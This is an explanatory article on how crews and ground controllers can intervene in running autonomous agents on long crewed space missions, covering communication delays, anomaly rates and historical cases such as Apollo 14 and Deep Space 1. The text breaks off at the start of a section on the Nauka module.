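# Human online control of autonomous agents on long crewed space missions

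## What is human online control of a spacecraft's agents?

Human online control is the ability of people to change what an autonomous machine does while it is running. On a long crewed space mission, those people are the crew and the controllers on Earth, and the machines run the air and water supply, plan the day's work, look for faults and drive rovers. Suppose a rover is crossing a plain on Mars along a route planned by its software. It photographs a rock with unusual banding but keeps driving because the route has no stop there. A crew member at the base sees the picture, stops the rover, turns its camera back to the rock and perhaps operates its arm herself to take a sample. She then returns control to the software, which plans the rest of the drive from the rover's new position.

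*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, imagined a similar case in the late 1990s. On its typical day at a Mars base, rovers sample soil on their own and crew members step in only when a sample merits a closer look. The astronaut Jonny Kim did something similar in July 2025, when he directed a team of robots at a mock Martian site in Germany from aboard the International Space Station. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the experiment with the European Space Agency (ESA). According to DLR (2025), Kim could give the robots commands to carry out by themselves or take direct control of their movements. In one task, according to ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025), a four-legged robot found its own way over the terrain while Kim guided a humanoid with a mix of direct control and pre-set commands.

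### Agents and fixed automation

An agent here is software, with or without a robot body, that chooses actions towards goals without a human command for each step. *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2000) used the word for robots, life support systems and vehicle systems. An operator is any person, aboard or on Earth, who commands or supervises an agent. Online control covers changes to a running agent, not redesign or retraining before the mission.

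An agent differs from fixed automation, which carries out instructions that somebody wrote in advance. For example, a timer switches on the lamps over the crops at six every morning, even if the batteries are low. An agent with the goal of keeping the crops alive on the power available could switch the lamps on later. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) makes a similar distinction. It defines autonomy as the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and treats automation as separate, though autonomy often builds on it.

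NASA's Perseverance rover has both an agent that chooses its path and fixed automation that controls its wheel motors. Planners on Earth supply waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, and the agent picks the path between them. Engineers use a tool shown in NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* to see why it chose one path over the others.

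The distinction between automation and autonomy is less clear for the simplest systems. Dorais and colleagues count a household thermostat as a simple autonomous system, but under the definition used here it is automation, because it has one fixed response to each reading. The label matters little, since an operator may need to overrule either kind.

NASA's phrase "independently of external control" is harder to reconcile with online control because, read strictly, it means a system answering to an operator is not autonomous. The two are compatible if independence is a matter of degree and people can adjust it during operation, which engineers call adjustable autonomy. For example, a rover can run for a week without a command and still obey one that arrives on the eighth day.

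### Three layers of control

Software that runs physical equipment commonly has three layers, which work at different speeds. The heating of a crew cabin is a simple example.

The bottom layer consists of fast control loops. A cabin temperature loop, for example, repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a set point (the value it should hold, say 21 °C) and adjusts a heater to close the gap. If a fault lets the cabin lose heat faster than the heater can supply it, no heater setting will hold the temperature. A well-designed loop detects that it has left the conditions it can handle and alerts the layer above, a property that Dorais and colleagues call cognizant failure.

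The middle layer, the sequencer, puts actions in order and makes each one depend on the result of the last. For example, it might turn on a heater, check the temperature, and turn on a second heater if the cabin has not warmed. It also changes the set points of the control loops in the layer below, such as when the base goes from day to night, and keeps two subsystems from using the same resource at once.

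The planner, at the top, starts from goals and works out which sequences should run and when. Most homes don't need a planner for heating because the furnace and the water heater can run at the same time. On Mars energy is short, and power used to warm the cabin in the evening may not be available for another machine later that night. The planner therefore has to look hours ahead, and in some cases months. Wheat takes 60 to 80 days to grow, so decisions about planting it have to be made at least that long before the food is needed.

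Oxygen control can be divided the same way, with more at stake. In 1997, four people lived for 91 days in a closed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where plants turned carbon dioxide into oxygen and a waste incinerator consumed some of it. The control software used a three-layer design called 3T. The planner managed oxygen storage and divided the oxygen between the crew and the incinerator, the sequencer controlled gas flow to maintain the right concentrations, and the bottom layer operated the hardware.

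A person can intervene at any layer, and what she does at one layer affects the others. If she opens a valve by hand and the planner's record still shows it shut, the next plan will be based on incorrect information about the system.

### What an operator can change

From the smallest intervention to the largest, an operator can change the following:

1. A set point. A crew member who finds the sleeping quarters cold raises the target from 19 to 21 °C, and everything else runs as before.
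2. One action. She blocks the start of the second heater, because she has its cover off.
3. The plan. In an example from Dorais and colleagues, the crew inspect the water system in the morning and find a worn wick that will not last until the maintenance due later in the week. They ask the planning software to bring the job forward, and it rebuilds the schedule around the change.
4. A goal. Yesterday's soil analysis turned out to be interesting, so the crew give the rover the new aim of collecting more samples from that site.
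5. A standing rule, or policy (an explicit rule, kept apart from the agent's code, that permits, forbids or requires an action). The crew forbid the plant that makes fuel for the return flight to draw more than a certain share of the base's power at night. The rule then binds every later plan until someone lifts it.
6. The agent's degree of independence. In an earlier session of the experiment that Kim took part in, the astronaut Frank Rubio set how far a robot should act on its own, and at the push of a button he could have it do a whole task autonomously, as DLR (2023) reported.
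7. The code. Engineers on Earth find an error in the program that reads a pressure sensor and send a corrected version, which the crew install.

The order follows how much of the agent's later behaviour changes, not how dangerous the change is. A wrong oxygen set point could kill a crew, while a badly chosen goal for a rover may waste only an afternoon.

The sixth item has several parts. Dorais and colleagues list four: how complex the commands are that the system can execute, how many of its subsystems it controls, when it overrides a human, and how long it runs by itself. Each can change without the others. A crew member might let a rover drive itself for a month but take over its camera for ten minutes, which lowers the rover's independence in one respect and leaves it high in another.

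The seventh item, new code, is a borderline case under the definition. It changes the agent mid-mission, but it is also a small redesign and needs the testing that any redesign needs. The other six are quicker because the designers provided for them before launch. An operator can move a set point only if somebody made it adjustable, and can give a new goal only to software that takes goals as input. So although operators exercise online control in flight, it depends a good deal on decisions that engineers make years earlier.

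### Approval and supervision

In an arrangement often called "human in the loop", the operator must approve each action, so the agent proposes an action and waits for her answer. In another, often called "human on the loop", she supervises and can step in, so the agent acts without waiting and continues unless she intervenes.

A recent design relies mainly on approval. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes an onboard agent, built around a language model, that helps a crew work out what has gone wrong after an alarm. The crew may accept, modify, decline or defer its suggestions. They must authorise any action that alters the vehicle, except safing (automatically putting a system into a state where it can do no immediate harm), which can go ahead if people approved it beforehand. To gather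 information, the agent may choose from a fixed set of methods, such as asking the crew a question or having a robot carry out an inspection. Another piece of software checks whether each request is permissible and whether it needs someone's confirmation.

Their main scenario is a suspected ammonia leak on the way to Mars. Safing logic shuts off the affected ventilation at once. A robot then inspects the area and takes measurements. If the evidence suggests a faulty instrument, the crew must explicitly agree before the software resets it. The team ran the whole sequence on a prototype with a real mobile robot and a simulated ammonia reading. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but the researchers have not yet measured whether crews diagnose faults better with such a system.

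Approval takes human time for every action, and work stops while the human is asleep or busy. A cabin heater that asked permission each time it switched on would be worse than a manual one. Supervision takes less time, but it protects the crew only if someone notices a problem before it causes harm. Most sensible designs will probably require approval for actions that are hard to undo and use supervision for routine ones.

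People can also approve a whole plan in advance. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another world, covering 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later. A generative AI model chose the waypoints. Before sending the commands, NASA engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. This was careful human control but not online control, because Mars is too far away for anyone on Earth to steer the rover in real time once it had set off.

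### Operators and the delay between them

A crewed mission has operators in at least two places. Those aboard the spacecraft or on the destination's surface are close to the machines, but they are few and have little time. Those on Earth are flight controllers, engineers who know particular systems, and scientists who want to point an instrument at something. Dozens of people monitored a space shuttle's systems around the clock during a flight, while Dorais and colleagues expected a first Mars crew of four to six. Most of the expertise is therefore on Earth, and what those experts can do for a running agent depends on the round-trip signal time.

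Radio travels at the speed of light, so the one-way delay is distance divided by the speed of light:

t = d / c

Here d is the distance between the spacecraft and Earth, and c is the speed of light, 299,792,458 metres per second. Royal Museums Greenwich gives the Moon's average distance as 384,400 km, so the one-way delay is about 1.3 seconds. For Mars, the delay varies by a factor of seven as Earth and Mars orbit the Sun.

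| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Question and answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, nearest | 363,104 km | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Moon, farthest | 405,696 km | 1.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 55.7 million km | 3 min 6 s | 6 min 12 s |
| Mars, average | 225 million km | 12 min 31 s | 25 min |
| Mars, farthest | 401.3 million km | 22 min 19 s | 44 min 37 s |

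These figures are minimums, because relays and signal processing add to the delay. For crews on the lunar surface, planners give delays of about 3 to 10 seconds one way. Published ranges for Mars also differ a little. ESA's *Adventures in time and space* gives four to 25 minutes, and the upper figure is more than distance alone can explain.

A crew may never be at Mars when the planet is nearest Earth and the communication delay is only three minutes. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd computed the delay along four possible trajectories that leave Earth in 2039. Throughout the crew's time at Mars, the delay was between 15 and 21 minutes on the long-stay missions and between 17 and 20 minutes on the short-stay missions.

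The delay also means that controllers only see what has already happened. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that the agency's control centre works with two times for every event, when it happens at the spacecraft and when the news reaches Earth. For the landing of NASA's Curiosity rover, the two times were more than 13 minutes apart.

If the one-way delay between the rover and Earth is 20 minutes, a photograph that the rover takes of the banded rock at noon reaches Earth at 12:20. If a scientist immediately sends the order to stop, it arrives at 12:40, by which time a rover moving at 100 metres an hour has travelled about 67 metres. The crew member at the base gets the same photograph almost at once and can stop the rover while the rock is still beside it.

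## Why not program the agents before launch and leave them alone?

Settling an agent's behaviour before launch has real advantages. Engineers have years to work on it, they can test the exact version that will fly, and no one who is tired or frightened can make it worse during the mission. If engineers could foresee everything the mission will meet, online control would add little except more chances to make mistakes. The case for online control is that they can't foresee every fault that someone will need to correct or every opportunity that someone will need to notice.

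### How often something urgent goes wrong

The best evidence on faults comes from *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen et al., 2022), for which NASA researchers and their colleagues went through the records of the International Space Station and the Apollo flights. For the station, they searched a database of "items for investigation", in which NASA logs problems for its engineers to look into. The paper reports that the station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019, of which 33 were incidents in the vehicle's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis.

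An anomaly counted as urgent if it affected a critical system, used up an essential resource or involved uncertainty. Uncertainty meant that no set procedure covered the problem, that somebody had to work out the cause, and that the time to effect (the time between the start of a hazard and its harmful result) might be short. Uncertainty matters most here, because engineers can program a known procedure into an agent before launch. But an anomaly could be urgent without involving uncertainty, so some of the 33 may have been problems that a set procedure covered.

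Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that the station averaged 1.7 incidents a year over its life. The rate was three to four a year during "burn-in", the first six years, when new equipment shows its defects. Those years account for 18 to 24 of the 33 incidents, which leaves about one a year or fewer for the rest of the period. A Mars mission of two or three years would take place entirely within the burn-in of its own equipment, so Valinia and colleagues think the higher rate may be the better guide.

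Apollo had a worse record over a much shorter time. Its 11 crewed flights had 362 anomalies, 35 of them urgent. On 10 of the 11, the crew relied heavily on Mission Control's real-time expertise to deal with a significant anomaly.

*Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*, by Panontin, Parisi and colleagues, also uses the number 35, but for something else. It is how many of the station's 67 high-priority items involved malfunctions in vehicle systems such as cooling, power and life support, whether or not they were urgent. A chart by Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*, covers a slightly different period, 2000 to 2019, and has 68 high-priority items and the same 33 urgent incidents. Dividing 33 by those 20 years gives roughly the published rate of 1.7 a year.

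There is a larger discrepancy in the number of urgent incidents. In 2021, several of the same researchers counted 18 of the 67 as urgent, not 33, in *Extreme Problem Solving* (McTigue, Parisi and colleagues). The period and total were the same, so they probably classified the incidents differently. The earlier count gives a rate of about one urgent incident a year.

### What the rates imply for a Mars mission

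Dorais and colleagues used a mission plan with 150 days of travel to Mars, 619 days there and 110 days back, a total of 879 days, or 2.41 years. At 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, the crew should expect about 4.1 during the mission.

The simplest way to get from an expected number to a probability is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate. The chance of getting through a time t with no event is then:

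P(none) = e^(−rt)

Here r is the yearly rate, t is the time in years, and e is about 2.718. For an expected 4.1 events the chance of none is about 1.7%. (It is a coincidence that the rate and the percentage share the same digits.) The other published counts give different results:

| Urgent anomalies a year | Basis | Expected in 879 days | Chance of none in 879 days | Chance of at least one in the 150-day outbound trip |
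|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Station, count of 18 | 2.4 | 9% | 34% |
| 1.7 | Station, count of 33 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 50% |
| 3 | Station burn-in, lower figure | 7.2 | 0.07% | 71% |
| 4 | Station burn-in, upper figure | 9.6 | 0.007% | 81% |

Valinia and colleagues put the likelihood of a high-consequence problem of uncertain origin during the transit to Mars at over 50%, and called that estimate conservative. The estimate fits the second row of the table and the rows below it.

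These numbers are only a rough guide to a Mars mission. The rate is not constant, as the station's burn-in shows, and anomalies are not independent, since one failed pump can cause trouble in everything it cools. The station also differs from a Mars ship and gets regular deliveries of spare parts. Apollo shows how misleading it can be to apply the rate from one kind of mission to another. The slides that Buckland and colleagues presented with their paper in July 2022 give an average of about three anomalies of all kinds per day of flight. That implies some 120 days of flight and an urgent problem every three or four days. At that rate, an 879-day mission would have more than 250 urgent problems. A Mars crew is unlikely to face anywhere near that many, because Apollo packed launches, dockings and landings into flights of under two weeks, while a Mars crew will spend months coasting.

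Uncertainty about the rate also makes a mission with no urgent anomalies more likely than the model predicts. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one or three a year. At the average rate of two, the formula gives a 0.8% chance of no urgent anomaly. But the chance is 9% at one a year and 0.07% at three, so the overall chance is the average of those, about 4.5%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is low. Even at one anomaly a year, though, the chance of at least one during the mission is 91%.

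NASA tracks this danger as a formal risk. It was once called the "HSIA risk", after the human-systems integration architecture (the arrangement of crew, ground experts, machines and data that keeps a mission going). It is now called the Earth-independent operations risk, as *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) explains. NASA's summary page, *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, describes it as the possibility that a crew without today's ground support will be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions or to perform safety-critical procedures.

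Each rating combines a likelihood score and a consequence score. In the slides by Buckland and colleagues, the likelihood is 5 for every type of mission, including a short stay in Earth orbit. The consequence rises from 2 in Earth orbit to 3 for missions to the lunar surface and 5 for a Mars mission of 730 to 1,224 days. The rating rises with distance because the same malfunction is harder to survive when help, spare parts and a way home are further away.

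Uncrewed spacecraft respond to unfamiliar events by entering a safe state and waiting for Earth. Programming the same response into a crewed spacecraft may not be enough, because people still need oxygen and cooling while they wait. Panontin and colleagues warn that entering a safe state will not always be sufficient, or even possible.

### Opportunities nobody planned for

Dorais and colleagues gave mostly routine reasons for letting a crew intervene at a Mars base. Somebody has to switch off part of a system's automatic control to calibrate it, recharge its batteries or repair it. Some life support processes lacked sufficiently sensitive and reliable built-in sensors, so a person had to take samples by hand and adjust the controls. Equipment that has partly failed may still be useful if the crew can set it up to run in a limited way. Crews also have preferences, such as the order in which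 a job is done.

Engineers can prepare for much of this before launch. They know that a pump will need maintenance, though not on which day, so they can build a maintenance mode for it. They can also turn the most common preferences into settings. Somebody still has to choose the mode or setting during the mission, but few people would object to such a mild form of online control.

Novel situations are harder to plan for. Dorais and colleagues judged that the rovers of their near future could not carry out an order to go out for ten days, find interesting images and soil samples, and come back safely. A rover with current software could do far more with such an order. Yet what counts as interesting depends on what scientists know, and every sample changes that. Even if a rover left Earth with a perfect grasp of its scientists' interests, that information would be out of date a year later.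 This part of the argument may outlast the rest because it applies even to highly capable agents. Dorais and colleagues similarly noted that people would sometimes want more direct control even of a rover that could carry out the order reliably.

Their examples are imagined, but there is a real one from Apollo 17. In December 1972 the astronaut Harrison Schmitt, a geologist, noticed unexpected orange soil during a scheduled stop at the rim of a small crater called Shorty. He and Eugene Cernan dug a trench and took samples in the little time they had there. The soil was largely tiny beads of volcanic glass from an eruption more than three billion years ago. This is a good example of people benefiting from something they had not planned to see. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the two men had no software to redirect and a well-designed robot might have been able to pick out the odd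 colour itself.

The case from opportunities generally has less evidence than the case from errors. NASA logs equipment failures, but nobody keeps a database of missed opportunities, such as rocks that a rover drove past. Missing a fault in the oxygen supply can also kill the crew, whereas missing a sample only loses some science, so faults have to come first if the two compete for the crew's attention.

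### Four people and the work of eighty

So far the facts seem to support more human control, but they also support more autonomy, because a crew cannot watch everything that ground controllers now watch for it.

More than 80 experts on Earth, across 22 specialities, support the station at any given time. Valinia and colleagues found that the ground team spends hundreds of person-hours a day monitoring data and resolving anomalies. By contrast, a Mars base schedule that Dorais and colleagues reproduced from earlier NASA planning gives each person one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate, maintain and repair the base. The rest of the day is divided into 14 hours for sleep, meals and other personal needs, seven for productive work and two for other overheads.

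For a crew of four, that hour comes to four person-hours a day. Giving up all science and construction would free another 28, for a total of 32, which is still far short of hundreds. The schedule was also optimistic for so small a crew, because it was based on eight people, and Dorais and colleagues expected a smaller crew to need more maintenance time per person. In the 1997 closed-chamber test, four people spent about an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair, with engineers outside supporting them around the clock.

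The crew would be short of experience as well as hours. Valinia and colleagues compared the ground team's roughly 660 years of experience on specific systems with about 91 years of relevant work experience for a notional crew of four. The astronauts would be generalists, trained in everything from plumbing to medicine, and some of their training would be years old by the time they needed it. A training expert quoted in slides by Buckland and colleagues argues that four people with 25 years each at four consoles could not replace ten people with ten years each at ten consoles, even though the totals are equal, because each console requires its own knowledge.

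The alternative to agents is more people. Wu recalls in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* that Wernher von Braun took Antarctic explorers as his model and proposed sending at least 70 people to Mars. Nuclear submarines, which also go without contact for long periods, carry 50 to 100 crew members with relevant expertise. Everest expeditions are small but short. Valinia and colleagues found no evidence base, inside or outside NASA, for how a small group dependent on complex equipment could survive a long expedition without real-time support.

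With four to six people aboard, software will have to do most of the monitoring and nearly all of the routine control. Dorais and colleagues accepted this and aimed to make human intervention as capable as possible and as seldom necessary as possible. An agent that needed frequent correction would use up the time it was meant to save. In slides from 2025, Wu repeats a warning from earlier research that automation can increase people's workload when things go wrong if its designers did not plan for how people would work with it.

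### Faults in the vehicle and errors in the agent

The anomaly counts are good evidence that unexpected problems occur and that people have had to solve them quickly, but not of how often anyone needed to change what an agent was doing. The 33 urgent incidents on the station were in vehicle systems, and a problem like a jammed valve is not an agent's mistake. Data from the station could hardly show how often agents need correcting, since controllers on Earth command most of the vehicle themselves and leave comparatively little for an agent to get wrong.

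The counts also don't show that only people could have made the diagnoses. People made them because they were there to do it. A database of surgical operations from 1950 would show that people performed all of them, but would be a poor guide to what machines could later do.

There is good reason to think that vehicle faults affect agents indirectly. Any agent that runs equipment relies on assumptions about that equipment, and an unforeseen fault can make some of them false. Suppose a spacecraft loses half its cooling and the crew switch off a laboratory furnace to reduce the heat. The planning software detects an idle furnace and an experiment behind schedule, so it switches the furnace back on. The software is following its rules correctly, but it needs a new one. Until someone can add it, the crew will have to keep turning the furnace off or unplug it.

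Engineers cannot write a rule before launch for every combination of fault and agent. They could write one about furnaces and lost cooling, and probably would, because loss of cooling is a well-known hazard. But the anomalies that matter most here are the ones nobody had a procedure for.

Agents can also cause anomalies. Buckland and colleagues count autonomous systems among the features that can prevent malfunctions or, through bad design or added complexity, make them more frequent and severe. *Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, includes automation failures and unexpected interactions between systems among the critical malfunctions in which human intervention is often the last resort. A Mars vehicle with dozens of agents would presumably have more such failures than the station, but the station's record is not enough to estimate how many.

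The anomaly counts are fairly good evidence that people were needed to solve problems, at least with the software of the time. The conclusion that people also need to change running agents depends on this further reasoning as well. The reasoning seems sound, but it would be more convincing with a count of cases in which an agent's assumptions failed after a fault and somebody had to correct the agent.

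### Will better agents remove the need?

The most serious objection is that the need for human online control is temporary. If software becomes better than people at diagnosing strange faults, the crew's ability to intervene will matter less and might even become a hazard.

The NASA group has been sceptical. The slides by Buckland and colleagues list the idea that artificial intelligence will address anomalies as one of four "erroneous assumptions", alongside faith in more reliable hardware, continued help from Mission Control and more training. Their argument is milder than that label suggests. They say that none of the four will be enough alone and that a mission needs progress in all of them. In their paper, Buckland and colleagues go further and say that AI will not replace human creativity, critical thinking and problem-solving, but they offer little support for this. McTigue and colleagues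 were more careful, calling humans the superior adaptive problem-solvers "when compared to existing technology". They were writing in 2021, so their judgement cannot settle what an agent will be able to do on a flight in the late 2030s.

NASA's plans have moved closer to the objector's position. Wu's slides list systems that can solve unanticipated, novel problems as the hardest challenge in onboard anomaly response, so such systems are at least a goal. *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that in January 2026 the agency asked companies about software that generates hypotheses about unanticipated faults, predicts how long the crew has before harm results, and writes and checks new procedures. NASA was evaluating this technology on power distribution, urine processing and carbon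 dioxide removal, partly with data from the station. The request was for planning only, and the crew would still lead the response. But writing a new procedure for a fault nobody foresaw is close to the creative work that Buckland and colleagues reserved for people.

The station's average anomaly rate gives a rough estimate of how reliable the agents would have to be if left alone. At that rate, the expected number of urgent anomalies is 4.1. If onboard software could resolve 90% of them without help, the expected number left for the crew would fall to 0.4, but the chance of at least one would still be about a third. At 99%, the chance would be 4%. To bring it below 1%, the software could fail on no more than about one urgent anomaly in 400. The same doubts about the Poisson model apply here, and a failure would not always be fatal.

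Software may well reach that standard, but engineers would also have to show before launch that it does. To be 95% confident of a failure rate below one in 400, they would need to see the software resolve about 1,200 representative anomalies in a row. The station had 33 in two decades. Simulators can supply thousands more, but a person or program has to invent them, and mission planners worry about the faults that nobody thought to invent. A crew of four might also fail on the same anomaly, or override an agent that was right. Keeping the ability to intervene makes sense if the crew would fix more situations than they made worse, which depends heavily on how well they understand the system.

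Dorais and colleagues argued, more practically, that it is simpler to design a control system that can call on a human for help than one that must handle any situation by itself. Much of the development time and computing power for a fully autonomous rover would go to the many situations it would probably never encounter. This argument is somewhat weaker now than in the 1990s, because engineers no longer have to write out each situation by hand for an agent built around a general-purpose language model. But it still applies to testing. If an agent can stop and ask for help, engineers have to show that it works in common cases and recognises when it is outside them, which is less work than showing that it works in every case.

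The weak point is that the agent has to recognize when it needs help. This is easy enough for a cabin's heating loop, but an agent with a mistaken diagnosis may have no sign that anything is wrong and will carry on without asking anyone. A crew that could act only on request couldn't help in that case, so the designers also have to let people step in without being asked.

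## What have past missions shown about stepping in during flight?

Crews and controllers have often had to step in without an alarm to prompt them. On Apollo 14 in 1971, the landing computer raised no alarm, but people in Houston noticed that one bit in its memory was wrong, and the crew had to work around it before they could land. The software in that case, and in most of the others here, was fixed automation, not an agent, but people still had to notice the problem in time, find a way into the system and avoid making things worse.

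### Apollo 14 and the false abort signal

In February 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were circling the Moon in their lunar module, Antares, a few hours before landing. Pressing the module's Abort button during the descent would make the guidance computer stop the landing and fly the module back to orbit. Data sent to Earth showed the computer receiving an abort command, although nobody wanted to abort. The command had no effect yet because the descent program was not running, but after ignition it would have ended the landing.

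*Day 5, part 3*, a radio transcript edited by Woods, Feist and colleagues (2020), shows how Houston narrowed the problem down. The crew first cleared the signal by pressing the button and resetting it. When the signal returned about 70 minutes later, Fred Haise, the astronaut speaking for Mission Control, asked Mitchell to tap the panel around the button, and the signal cleared again. That suggested something loose in the switch. NASA's mission report lists a scrap of metal inside the switch as the most probable cause. The report counts four false signals, but in the transcript Houston told the crew there had been five.

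The signal could return at any moment during the descent, so engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had developed the guidance system, looked for a way to make the computer ignore it. *Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) explains that the routine they had to work around checked every quarter of a second whether a flag in memory allowed aborts and whether the button's signal was on. If both were true and no abort program was already running, the routine started one.

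Don Eyles, a programmer at MIT, first considered clearing the flag. However, the computer set it again 0.2 seconds after ignition, so Mitchell would have had to clear it with the engine already running. A false signal in the few seconds before he did so would still have aborted the landing. To prevent this, the engineers had Mitchell enter 71, the number of an abort program, in the memory location that held the number of the current program. The routine would then treat an abort as already under way and do nothing.

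The first simulation of this trick ended in a crash. Drake (1971), in *LM Hybrid Simulator Support of The Apollo 14 Mission*, reports that the Abort button had no effect, as intended, but the descent guidance never started, so the module stayed in its initial attitude until it hit the surface. The routine that controlled ignition read the same memory location. Unless it found 63, the number of the landing program, it would neither throttle up the engine nor allow the guidance to begin. The procedure already had the crew throttle up by hand. The engineers added a step to start the guidance as well, and the next simulation succeeded. The final procedure was:

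1. Before ignition, Mitchell entered 71 as the current program.
2. About 26 seconds after ignition, Shepard pushed the throttle to full.
3. Mitchell set the flag that let the descent guidance start.
4. He cleared the flag that allowed aborts.
5. He restored 63 as the current program, and Shepard moved his throttle to minimum so that the computer could control the engine.

This took about 65 keystrokes, nearly 50 of them after ignition. *Landing at Fra Mauro*, the landing transcript edited by Jones (1995), shows Mitchell entering the post-ignition keystrokes in about a minute. The crew also gave up some protection, because any abort would have to use the backup guidance system.

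Houston first mentioned the signal about three and a half hours before ignition. Haise read out an early version of the fix before Antares went behind the Moon, then replaced it with a better one when the module reappeared. He finished reading it out about 23 minutes before ignition, roughly when MIT finished its tests. Mitchell read one number back wrongly, and Haise corrected him within seconds.

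If the one-way delay had been 20 minutes, as it can be at Mars, Haise's last words would have reached the crew three minutes before ignition, and the first entry was due about a minute before that. Nobody could have corrected the misread number in time. But the crew could have waited about two hours for another orbit, which Haise had already given them as the fallback. The delay would probably have postponed the landing without preventing it.

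Mitchell later told Jones that the workaround had also kept the landing radar from locking on during the descent, but the evidence is against this. Fjeld writes that the radar had switched to the wrong range scale 38 seconds before the crew entered the masking steps, and NASA's report attributes the problem to noise in a radar working beyond its design range. Mitchell still had good reason to suspect the workaround, because of what its first version had done in the simulator. NASA changed the software for later flights so that a crew could lock out the abort command.

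### The agent that stalled on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent was much more like the agents that a Mars crew would use. Operators gave it goals, and it made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. In May 1999, NASA let it control Deep Space 1, an uncrewed probe, in an experiment that Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

Soon after the start, the team was alarmed to see the planner searching for a plan along a different path from the one it had taken in ground tests, and nobody knew why. The plan turned out to be correct. The probe had a different list of asteroid targets from the test computers, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. If the operators had stopped the agent as soon as it did something unfamiliar, they would have stopped one that was working properly.

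The real fault appeared the next morning, about 20 hours into the run, when the agent failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Its plan had stalled, but the data showed that the rest of the agent was working normally and the probe was in no apparent danger. The operators therefore took time to get more information from the agent with low-level commands before they stopped it. By late afternoon they had found that two processes in the part that carried out plans were each waiting for a signal from the other. This happened only if the processes reached a certain point in the wrong order, which they had never done in thousands of chances on the ground.

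The team wrote a patch and designed a new six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. They tested the two together in about ten hours overnight. The managers of Deep Space 1 approved the new run but refused the patch, because they thought it needed more testing. They accepted the known bug because it was unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday the agent ran again without the patch and met the remaining objectives.

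The decision to fly the software with a known bug, even though a fix was ready, was sensible because correcting the code would have created a new version that was less thoroughly tested than the old one. Largely for this reason, the team's review board had rejected 18 of 66 requested code changes before the flight, including six of the last ten. Giving the agent different goals was less risky because the designers had built it to accept them.

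The operators could also disable Remote Agent with a single command. The ordinary flight software cut the agent off from the rest of the probe and then shut it down, so the command would work even if the agent had stalled. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control was important in persuading the managers to allow the experiment.

The communication delay from Mars would have made little difference here because the operators had hours to spare. A crew would have less time if an agent stalled in the same way while venting an oxygen tank, for example.

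### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

The International Space Station carries heat away from its equipment in loops of water inside the cabin and loops of ammonia outside. The two meet at heat exchangers. If an exchanger broke, toxic ammonia could enter the water and then the cabin air.

At 3:58 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015, software on the International Space Station warned of a toxic atmosphere. According to *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015), the warning was triggered when a reservoir's fluid reading jumped and the pressure rose in one water loop, as they would if ammonia were leaking in. Two seconds later, three cards in the computer that relayed the readings failed their self-tests, and controllers could no longer see the fluid level.

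The crew put on breathing masks, moved into the Russian part of the station and closed the hatch. It is unclear whether the crew or software stopped the ventilation between the modules. Harding lists this among the crew's emergency steps, while Lopez-Francos and colleagues write that software did it. Stopping the ventilation was right in either case, even though the reading was wrong, because a real leak could have killed people and responding to a false alarm meant losing only a day's work.

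But the emergency response then produced false evidence of a leak. Controllers soon let the crew back in because the cabin pressure had not risen. Then it did rise, as it would in a real leak, and the crew had to leave again. Controllers eventually concluded that stopping the ventilation had raised the pressure, perhaps helped by the other emergency measures. The one instrument that could have measured ammonia in the empty modules was unplugged, and the crew could not reach it from their side of the hatch.

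To find the cause, the controllers restarted the water loop with the suspect heat exchanger bypassed. They also restarted the faulty computer, and when its readings returned, the fluid level was normal. According to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015), the crew re-entered in masks at about 2:06 p.m., ten hours after the alarm, and found no ammonia.

People let the safety response run without overriding the alarm, investigated while the crew were safe, and then reversed the response. A Mars crew could evacuate a module just as quickly, because evacuating needs no help from Earth. The diagnosis would be harder. Engineers on the ground spent most of a day on it, and with a one-way delay of 20 minutes, each question to the crew would add at least 40 minutes. The crew could wait that long only if they had somewhere else with breathable air, and a Mars ship might have no equivalent of the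 Russian segment.

### Nauka's thrusters

On 29 July 2021, a Russian laboratory module called Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, while still attached, it began firing its thrusters. A Russian official quoted in *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) said a software failure had led to a mistaken command to withdraw.

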